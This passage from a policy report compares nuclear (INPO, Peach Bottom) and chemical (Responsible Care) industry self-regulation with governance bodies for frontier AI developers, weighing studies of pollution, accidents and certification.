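The book's title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Their fear was reasonable, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had responded to Three Mile Island with costly new requirements for the whole industry. INPO still makes the same argument. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry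 growth*, that a significant event at any plant creates challenges for all of them.

The utilities also share some of the costs directly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own, which insures almost all the property of US nuclear plants. NEIL can charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

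An accident at one nuclear plant would hurt every utility that owns one, which gives utilities a motive to police one another but doesn't make a careless owner more careful. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and the other utilities a combined $10 billion. A repair that costs $30 million and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves the owner an expected $20 million, so the owner may skip it. The same repair saves the other utilities an expected $100 million, so they have good reason to press for it. Each would still prefer to let another utility apply the pressure, and they can avoid that problem by paying a shared staff to do it.

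Cooperation was also easier for utilities than it is for AI developers. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies that sold power at regulated prices. Utilities in Illinois and Pennsylvania couldn't take each other's customers, so neither lost business by helping the other prevent a pump failure or gained any if the other had an accident. An AI developer may lose customers to a rival it helps, and may gain some if the rival has a scandal.

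### Inspections, grades and shared experience

INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every organization with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. About 375 people work there, including employees on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025.

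INPO's board consists of utility chief executives, who can also order changes at their own plants. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as scientists and educators, reviews INPO's work.

A full inspection goes roughly as follows:

1. The team studies data from the plant and may watch staff during a busy period, such as a refueling shutdown.
2. About 18 to 25 experts visit the plant. They observe work in areas such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies.
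3. They compare what they see with INPO's written standards, which often demand more than federal rules do.
4. They report the problems to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
5. The plant plans its repairs and changes, and INPO checks that it makes them.

INPO visits each plant about every two years. Since 2021, every second visit has been smaller, and its size depends on the plant's performance. INPO also monitors data from every plant between visits. It gives weaker plants more attention and help, often from someone at another utility who does the same job well.

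INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the other utilities' leaders. By around 2010, its president was meeting the chief executives in a private room at an annual conference and telling them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. This is an unusually direct comparison among peers, and it influences people who control budgets and appointments.

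INPO also circulates reports on equipment failures and mistakes at one plant to warn the others. In 2016, for example, it noticed an increase in events involving basic operator errors. It issued recommendations to the industry and made more than 20 special visits over the next two years. INPO says operators' performance then improved and stayed better.

### The regulator and the insurer

INPO's job is to push plants beyond the legal minimum, while the NRC enforces that minimum. A written agreement lets the NRC use some of INPO's data and, if the utility consents, observe some of INPO's inspections. When INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it first tells the utility to report it. If the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

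INPO has a more formal link to federal regulation through training. An accrediting board that INPO supports decides whether each plant's training programs are good enough, and the NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training rule. Place told Gallier that three of the five board members for each decision come from outside the nuclear utilities.

Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to take INPO seriously. Their insurer, NEIL, receives copies of INPO's evaluation reports and charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. A utility that leaves INPO has to show NEIL that it has equivalent oversight, and by 2010 none had tried. The NRC requires owners to insure their plants against accident damage, so a utility that lost its coverage might struggle to keep its license. INPO membership is therefore worth far more to a utility than membership in a voluntary standards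 body is likely to be to an AI developer.

Under INPO's escalation policy, if a member doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive goes to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and can finally suspend its membership. James Ellis, INPO's former chief, listed the numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds members accountable.

### Peach Bottom

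INPO's best-known confrontation was with the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history of the confrontation in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's board. He marked the letter private and confidential but asked the company to show it to the NRC. The company's president, Austin, sent it to the NRC 18 days later (Austin 1988).

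In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers also suspected that headquarters would overrule them if they tried to be strict.

INPO returned to Peach Bottom a year later, sooner than it normally would have, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The inspectors had recorded more than 430 deficiencies. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three others had received a 5.

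At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five findings, and the discussion then focused on those. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, the following week. He complained that the managers were using their knowledge to defend the status quo, and pointed out that even if a fifth of the findings were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more problems than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response and that an improvement program was already under way.

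That March, operators at Peach Bottom made a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators to avoid them. In April an INPO observer saw a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, and the operator's legs buckled. Neither of the supervisors watching corrected the adviser.

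The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors and warned Everett about the staff's complacency. INPO inspected again in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers how badly the operators were behaving. When this achieved nothing, they told the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the reasons included inattentive operators and managers' failure to find and correct the problem.

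The company's own investigation produced allegations that almost every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

More than two years before the shutdown, INPO had identified the underlying fault, which was that the company's leaders tolerated low standards. But it hadn't discovered that operators were sleeping, and it had raised the plant's grade less than five months before the NRC closed it. Some later accounts credit INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter instead credits the General Electric engineers with exposing the operators' conduct.

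INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that management's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September management still told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters, but the NRC did not accept this. INPO inspected the plant again that month and gave it another rating of 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, Everett asked why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

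In December the company refused to let INPO read the material from its internal investigation. It agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable, and he recommended bringing in enough outsiders to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman, and provided a copy for each director.

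When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that management accepted full responsibility but that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other senior executives later lost their jobs. In July the NRC's executive director proposed action against both the company and the shift operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The reactors didn't run again until 1989.

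The company had resisted INPO's criticism for about three years, and its reactors had kept running for the first 27 months. INPO's lowest grade and direct appeals to the chief executive did not change the company enough, even in an industry with a strong sense of shared fate. The case against the executives became much more effective after the regulator shut the plant down and it stopped earning money. INPO's work was still valuable because it gave the board an expert account that contradicted management's.

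### Plant performance since 1980

US nuclear plants have become much more reliable. According to the federal Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO reported in its chapter for the NRC that the median plant scored above 93% on a similar measure at the end of 2024.

The grades INPO gives plants have improved too. By around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, the best grade, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. These figures are weaker evidence because INPO both sets the standards and awards the grades.

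Recent progress has been less even. Emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of events that could be precursors to something worse. In an account dated January 2025, it described this goal as "proving to be challenging", but a year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements may be true if the early targets were easy.

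INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the long improvement, and Place himself gave most of it to the utilities. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had financial reasons to keep their plants running. Some of the worst plants also closed, which would have raised the average even if no other plant had improved. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare its members with similar American plants outside it.

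Changes in ownership probably also mattered. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power in those markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, associated deregulation and consolidation with a 10% increase in operating performance, which came mainly from fewer and shorter shutdowns. INPO was already inspecting these plants before the sales, so its inspections alone can't explain the gain.

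The absence of another meltdown is encouraging but doesn't settle whether INPO made plants safer. American plants have accumulated roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the risk of a meltdown without INPO were 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be about e^(−4,500/5,000), or 41%. If INPO had made plants ten times safer, the chance would be 91%. The clean record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely with a tenfold improvement as with none.

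The industry has also had at least one close call. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. In 2003, INPO began special visits to look for such leaks and corrosion.

INPO has probably made plants safer, because it finds specific faults, follows up on them and spreads the solutions. The available evidence can't show by how much.

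### Secrecy and candor

INPO keeps its plant reports and grades confidential, and members may not share them outside their own organizations except in agreed cases, such as with the insurer. People who live near a plant can't find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an organization that depends on the industry's money can be impartial, and the secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to judge.

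INPO argues, much as the Frontier Model Forum does, that people speak frankly only if what they say stays private. A technician might not admit to skipping a check if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Executives might dispute every criticism if a bad grade could affect their company's share price.

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency, and sued when the NRC refused. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled 7 to 4 that the NRC could keep the reports confidential. The court held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily if the company wouldn't normally publish it.

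The ruling protected INPO's secrecy without establishing that people need it to speak candidly. An earlier panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk, but under the new rule INPO no longer had to prove that it did.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is plausible for individual workers, but the Peach Bottom case weakens it for executives. The company's managers were defensive in private meetings and withheld their investigation from INPO, although INPO had kept its criticism confidential for years. Austin resigned only after the criticism became public. INPO could probably protect its sources and still publish each plant's grade after a delay of a few years.

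INPO's secrecy also does less harm than it would in an industry without a strong regulator. The NRC inspects every plant and publishes most of its findings, so the public can learn a good deal about a plant's safety without seeing INPO's reports.

### Cooperation under competition

The sale of plants to competing companies tested whether cooperation depended on monopoly. INPO says that plant operators have continued to share safety information, though they keep data about power markets to themselves. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not get worse after reactors changed owners and improved on some measures.

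These companies still compete less directly than AI developers do, because electricity from one reactor is the same as electricity from another. A plant owner can explain how it maintains a pump without giving away a product advantage. Developers of new reactor types are more like AI companies in this respect, since each hopes its own design will win the market. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO was drafting nondisclosure agreements so that some of these developers would talk to it, and that it had hardly communicated with others.

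In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It is too early to tell whether its competitors will follow, or how much they will share if they do.

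## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies also learned from a disaster that they shared a reputation. In response, they created Responsible Care, a safety program that asked its members to follow a set of codes and report on their own progress. It had no inspectors and gave no grades. Unlike INPO, it covered only part of its industry, so researchers can compare its members with similar companies that stayed out.

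### Bhopal and the start of the program

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), call it the deadliest industrial accident on record. They found that before Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the same branch of the industry by an average of about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1%.

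The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

Canada's chemical association introduced the first version of Responsible Care in 1986. Accounts differ on when its American counterpart followed. Debra Phillips, who managed the program for the American association, wrote in 2006 that the association adopted it in October 1988, while King and Lenox write that members ratified it in October 1989.

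### Codes without enforcement

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Every member had to commit formally to ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, emergency planning with neighbors, and the safe use of products. They contained more than 100 management practices, but the program had no way to make companies carry them out.

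The codes also prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first there was no deadline, and only a consultant saw individual companies' results. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

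The association tightened the program slowly. In 1994 it offered members an optional review, which checked whether a company had a procedure but not whether the procedure worked. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and began naming the slowest members to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking, which was closer than the earlier measures to what INPO's president did at the annual conference.

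Chemical distributors, which had their own association and code, were stricter. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept these requirements, because the manufacturers that supplied them were already auditing them under Responsible Care, and many distributors preferred one common audit to several different ones.

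### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the releases that plants above a certain size report each year. Their sample covers 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

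The study weights 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so the study counts those amounts as equal.

Large plants naturally emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore predicted each plant's emissions from its size s, measured by its workforce, with a separate equation for each branch of the industry in each year:

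predicted emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's score is the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, on a standardized scale. A positive score means the plant emits more than predicted. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

The table gives the estimated difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members. A negative number means members improved more slowly. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

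| Method | Companies | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Compare members with non-members, adjusting for size, starting emissions and other differences | −0.045 (−0.072 to −0.018) | −0.021 (−0.037 to −0.005) |
| Compare the same company or plant in and out of the program | −0.070 (−0.148 to 0.008) | −0.009 (−0.050 to 0.032) |

With the first method, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The gap is modest relative to the standard deviation of companies' yearly improvement, which was about 0.4. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so slower improvement doesn't mean that members' pollution was rising.

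The second method removes any fixed difference between companies, such as an unusual product, but it relies only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. It finds no significant difference. For whole companies, though, the range of estimates nearly rules out a benefit.

Members' slower improvement in the first row depends heavily on the adjustment for starting emissions. Without any adjustment, members and non-members improved at almost the same rate. But members started out dirtier, and dirty companies usually improve faster, so the model predicted faster improvement for them.

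That expectation may have been unfair. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or produced more per worker, and so looked dirtier than they were. The study is therefore stronger evidence that members did not improve faster than non-members, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. Members hadn't been improving significantly faster before 1990, so an early start doesn't explain the difference. Non-members may have sped up more because the program drew critics' attention to them.

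### Joining for cover and slackening afterwards

A voluntary code can fail because companies with poor records join it to shield themselves from criticism, a problem economists call adverse selection. These companies gain the most from a respectable label, and after an accident they can argue that they were following accepted practice. Stricter admission rules would help.

Companies may also make less effort after they join, because outsiders trust the label and stop pressing them. This is a form of moral hazard. Admission rules can't prevent it, but later inspections might.

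King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join Responsible Care. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as were larger, better-known ones and those that specialized in chemicals. But many of the members in 1990 presumably already belonged to the association when it adopted the program, so they can't have joined to hide behind the program. Companies that joined later were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the ones that left.

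The evidence for slackening is also thin in this study, since companies that joined late did not significantly change their pace. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized members, which suggest that responses varied widely. Some managers called Responsible Care a whole new way of thinking. Others said it had little effect beyond making them document what they already did. This let them free ride, much like the firm in the payoff tables that releases while its rival delays.

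### Separating membership from the kind of company that joins

Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. The program will look worse than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, and better than it is if companies that were going to clean up anyway join for the credit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem. They also doubted some of King and Lenox's data, which relied partly on a production ratio that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

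To address this problem, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work, because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the program should isolate the effect of membership. For companies with only one plant, the researchers used other predictors of membership, including whether the company had belonged to the association before the program existed.

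The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

This is much stronger evidence of slackening, because the method is designed to remove the effect of who joins. The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership. If Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the program would wrongly get the blame. If Dow instead developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it everywhere, the program would look better than it was. Statistical tests can catch some of these problems but not all.

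The estimate also varies with the sample and the model, and in an earlier draft the increases were smaller and appeared only in some versions. Both teams found no benefit, using different methods, and I put more weight on that than on the 15.9% figure.

### Fewer accidents and a better reputation

The same two economists found a far more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, before the program required outside checks. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched each member plant with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100, which would still save about $180 million a year.

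The size of this effect is very uncertain. The larger estimate implies that plants would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 each year, and the smaller estimate would cut that rate by only about 15%. The study also estimates that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants among only those accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the codes, which is odd because that is more than the estimated fall in all accidents. Still, someone who accepts the pollution study can't easily dismiss this one, since the two use similar data and methods.

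One plausible explanation for the contrast is that accidents financially hurt the company that has them. In Barnett and King's data, an accident that injured an average number of employees cut the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and a death cut it by a further 2.6%. Members therefore had good reason to use advice on preventing explosions. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, so a company that followed advice on reducing them would be spending money for someone else's benefit.

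Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King followed 735 companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. After the program began, the damage an average accident did to other companies' share prices became negligible. The damage fell for accidents at member companies, which the program had encouraged to open their plants to visitors and explain their risks. Members gained no more protection than non-members, so companies could benefit without adopting the codes.

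Other changes in the 1990s may also have calmed investors. But if the program did repair the industry's image while members' pollution fell no faster than non-members', it removed part of the pressure that had led companies to create it. King and Lenox similarly argue that a trade association can protect its members by changing public perceptions instead of the underlying problem.

### What certification added

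In 2002 the American Chemistry Council replaced Responsible Care's codes with a management system and required outside certification. Phillips explained that performance had leveled off in some areas and that government rules had largely caught up. The share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

Under the new rules, auditors had to certify each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the association would publish individual companies' performance data. Many members objected, worried about the cost during a downturn, and some feared that the program would become mere paperwork. By the spring of 2006, more than 50 headquarters and an estimated 100 plants had been certified.

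Two studies have looked for an effect of certification, taking 2005 as the year it became mandatory. Both compare the change at member plants with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. If emissions fell by 10% at member plants and 8% at the others, for example, the studies would attribute about 2 percentage points of the decline to certification.

| Study | Sample, 1996–2010 | Outcome | Average effect of certification |
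|---|---|---|---|
| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 plants | Emissions | None that the researchers could detect |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 plants of 566 companies | Probability and severity of accidents | Not statistically significant |

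These results are some evidence against the view that Responsible Care only needed an outside check. But certification may have come too late to make much difference, since more than 60% of members had already been through the optional review and the law already covered most of the requirements. Accidents are also rare, so the accident study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

What the auditors checked probably mattered as well. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company sets targets, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes, but a company can do all of this with easy targets. The auditors that AI developers must hire under the 2026 White House accord could have the same problem.

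Certification is also not a penalty, and King and Lenox had suggested that a program like this needs sanctions from well-informed outsiders, as INPO has through the NRC. The association designed a way to discipline members around this time, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, but the two studies measured the effect of certification as a whole, so they can't show what a credible threat of expulsion would have done.

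### The industry's defense

The association did little to defend the old program. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the program's vice president, Terry Yosie, responded to Lenox's findings by saying that Responsible Care had changed significantly that year and that the World Summit in Johannesburg had recognized it as a leading initiative. A manager at one member, Georgia-Pacific, said the company believed in the program's goals but couldn't give details of its compliance.

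King himself later praised the industry's response. He wrote for Tuck that it had resisted at first but then changed the program's leadership and added verification, and that his newer research seemed to show a positive effect. The two certification studies, which follow plants until 2010, are less encouraging.

In the program's defense, toxic emissions were only one part of it. Nash reports that all 16 companies in the interview study demanded more of their distributors than before and had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. A few had dropped distributors that fell short. Members could enforce these standards because they could take their business elsewhere, but they couldn't use that threat against one another.

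Today the association relies mostly on members' results. The American Chemistry Council (2025) states that members have a worker safety rate three times better than the chemical industry overall. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (American Chemistry Council, 2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures may well be accurate, but they don't show what the program contributed. Large companies with good safety departments may be more likely to join, and the 6% decline is reported without a figure for non-members.

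### Applying the results to six well-known companies

Responsible Care is good evidence that rivals can all sign a code, report progress every year and still do no better than companies that never signed. It is weaker evidence about a body as small as the Frontier Model Forum, because in a program of 160 companies the others could easily miss a member that made very little effort. Most chemical companies were also obscure. When King and Lenox surveyed business students, on average fewer than 4% recognized a given company or its brands.

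The Forum's six members are well known and watch one another's products closely. Peer pressure could work better among them than among chemical companies, and one or two might care enough about the industry's reputation to pay for more than their share of the work. The chemical studies can't test this because none includes a group that small. The comparison could also overstate how well self-regulation would work among AI companies. Installing a chimney filter costs money but doesn't usually let a competitor take the market, as delaying a model might.

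Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law had required members and non-members to report the same kinds of emissions every year since before the program began. AI developers publish no comparable figures on how long they test models or how well they protect model weights. Outsiders would therefore struggle to find out if the Forum's members were doing no better than other developers on these practices.

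## What separates the bodies that changed practice from those that did not

Responsible Care's mixed record on accidents and pollution comes from one group of companies under one set of rules. Comparing bodies is harder because they differ in many ways at once. In the table, "missing" means outsiders don't have the evidence to judge.

| Case | Task | How members ratify | Coverage | Detection lag | Outside backing | Cost of compliance | Evidence of changed practice |
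|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Share risk information; write guidance on tests and frameworks | Each company decides; all six signed the sharing agreement | Six American developers | Missing for internal practices | Weak; agencies may use its advice | Mostly low | Missing: no figures on sharing, and the main framework pledge came before its advice |
| Planned standards authority | Define pledges; set auditors' qualifications; support outside tests | Undecided | Three founders; Meta opposed | Depends on whether it tests models | None from government | Undecided | None yet; no confirmed launch by early December 2026 |
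| Pledges and White House accord | Testing, security, frameworks, audits | Each company signs and acts alone | 16 companies in 2023–24, 16 at Seoul, six in 2026 | Short for an unpublished document; missing for conduct | California law, for frameworks | Low to moderate | Most leading developers published frameworks; scores from before 2023 missing |
| Calls to slow development | Delay training or release | No agreement; leaders endorsed an essay | Leaders at four developers; Meta refused | Short for releases, probably long for training | None; antitrust law discourages agreement | High | Several pauses, but each company decided alone |
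| Basel Committee | Set minimum bank capital | Consensus, then each country's law | About 90% of world banking assets | Short for missing laws, a year or more for weak ones | Strong over banks, weak over countries | High | Strong for the 1988 accord, mixed for Basel III |
| INPO | Improve plant operation and training | Utilities accept inspections on joining | Every US operator | Up to two years between visits, less with plant data | Strong: regulator and insurer | Substantial, but rivals gain little | Good on particular faults; size of the overall effect missing |
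| Responsible Care | Cut pollution, accidents and product risks | Companies accept the codes on joining, then act alone | About a third of plants in the main study | About a year for emissions, longer for other practices | Weak before certification | Moderate | Fewer accidents, no faster fall in pollution |

The Basel Committee and INPO have the best evidence of changing a costly practice across most of an industry. The evidence for every AI case has an important gap, but that doesn't show that any of them failed.

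### Five conditions and their exceptions

Five conditions might explain why some bodies did better: members gain from the practice itself, departures from it are quickly visible, one member's failure harms all, someone outside the body can punish departures, and the most important rivals are members. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them, so statistics won't separate their effects. A counterexample can still show that a condition isn't enough alone, or that a body can succeed without it.

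Private gain could explain the contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry, but it doesn't explain why banks met the 1988 capital requirement. Banks rarely want to hold more capital than they have to, and they complied because their governments had made the requirement law. Private gain also doesn't guarantee good behavior. The Philadelphia Electric Company had strong financial reasons to run Peach Bottom well, yet its managers resisted INPO's criticism for years.

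Quick detection matters most when the only penalty is that rivals stop cooperating too, as in the repeated game. It achieves little when nobody responds. The United States visibly missed the Basel III deadline and still took years to get near a final rule. Yearly public figures on emissions did not push members of Responsible Care ahead of other companies. INPO, by contrast, managed with full inspections about every two years, though it missed the sleeping operators.

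Shared harm does not explain well why some bodies changed practice and others did not. Chemical companies suffered considerable shared harm after Bhopal, but it had little effect on their pollution. Nuclear utilities were in a similar position after Three Mile Island, but they also paid INPO's staff to go into one another's plants.

Outside punishment has the best record for costly practices, and both INPO and the Basel Committee relied on it. The clearest example is the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the company's leadership changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed the plant. Penalties also need a clear standard. California can fine a developer that violates its own safety framework, and developers have responded partly by writing frameworks that are hard to violate. Practices that cost little may not need a penalty, as the fall in chemical accidents suggests.

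Outside punishment and private gain also overlap. When the nuclear insurer charges less to cover a well-run plant, following INPO's advice saves the utility money. Investors likewise penalized chemical companies by marking down their shares after an accident. A body that can't change what a practice costs may therefore do best by persuading an insurer or a large customer to reward the practice.

The remaining condition, that the most important rivals belong, is easy to overrate. The United States and the EU belong to the Basel Committee, yet they got its lowest grades. The Seoul pledge included developers in China, France and South Korea, but no one was responsible for interpreting it. A small group can also start something that others later join, as the United States and Britain did with bank capital rules. But a single holdout may be enough to undo an agreement on restraint.

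### What Ostrom found in fisheries and irrigation systems

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share a resource that each of them is tempted to overuse. Many economists had assumed that such people would ruin it unless a government stopped them. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes how her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for ones detailed enough to compare, and kept 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

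Farmers managed 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of those performed well. Government agencies managed 12. Ostrom gives the agencies' success rate as 40% but counts seven successes, which would be 58%. The farmers' success rate was higher than either figure, though the samples are small and farmers may have taken on the easier systems.

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful groups shared, but gave up because the rules varied so much. Researchers had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take or do. She then looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles. Her experience suggests that copying INPO's two-year inspection cycle or the Basel Committee's four grades might not produce the same results.

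| Ostrom's principle | Position among frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | The Forum has defined members, but can't keep outsiders from competing or from damaging the industry's reputation |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A fixed cost for testing weighs more on a small developer than on Google |
| Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Companies take part; the public, which bears much of the risk, mostly doesn't |
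| Monitors who are users or answer to them, and who watch both behavior and the resource | Some companies have promised embedded evaluators, but there is no shared monitor |
| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations | The Forum has published none |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None; OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over a framework and no one ruled on it |
| Government respects the users' right to make their own rules | Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree |
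| Several layers of organization for large systems | Companies, industry bodies and agencies exist, but haven't settled who does what |

Ostrom's work supports some of the five conditions and challenges others. Every self-organized system her colleagues studied had monitoring and penalties. But the penalties didn't have to come from outside. In the fuller wording of *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, they can come from other users, officials who answer to the users, or both.

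Research on industry self-regulation gives less reason for optimism about penalties from inside an industry, and King and Lenox thought that outsiders had to impose them. The chemical distributors' expulsions are only a partial exception, because the distributors' suppliers also wanted the checks.

The difference may be that a farmer can't easily leave a village irrigation system. The canal is the only source of water, so losing access to it is a serious threat. An AI developer that leaves an advisory body keeps its models, customers and computing power, so AI developers will probably need more outside help than the farmers did.

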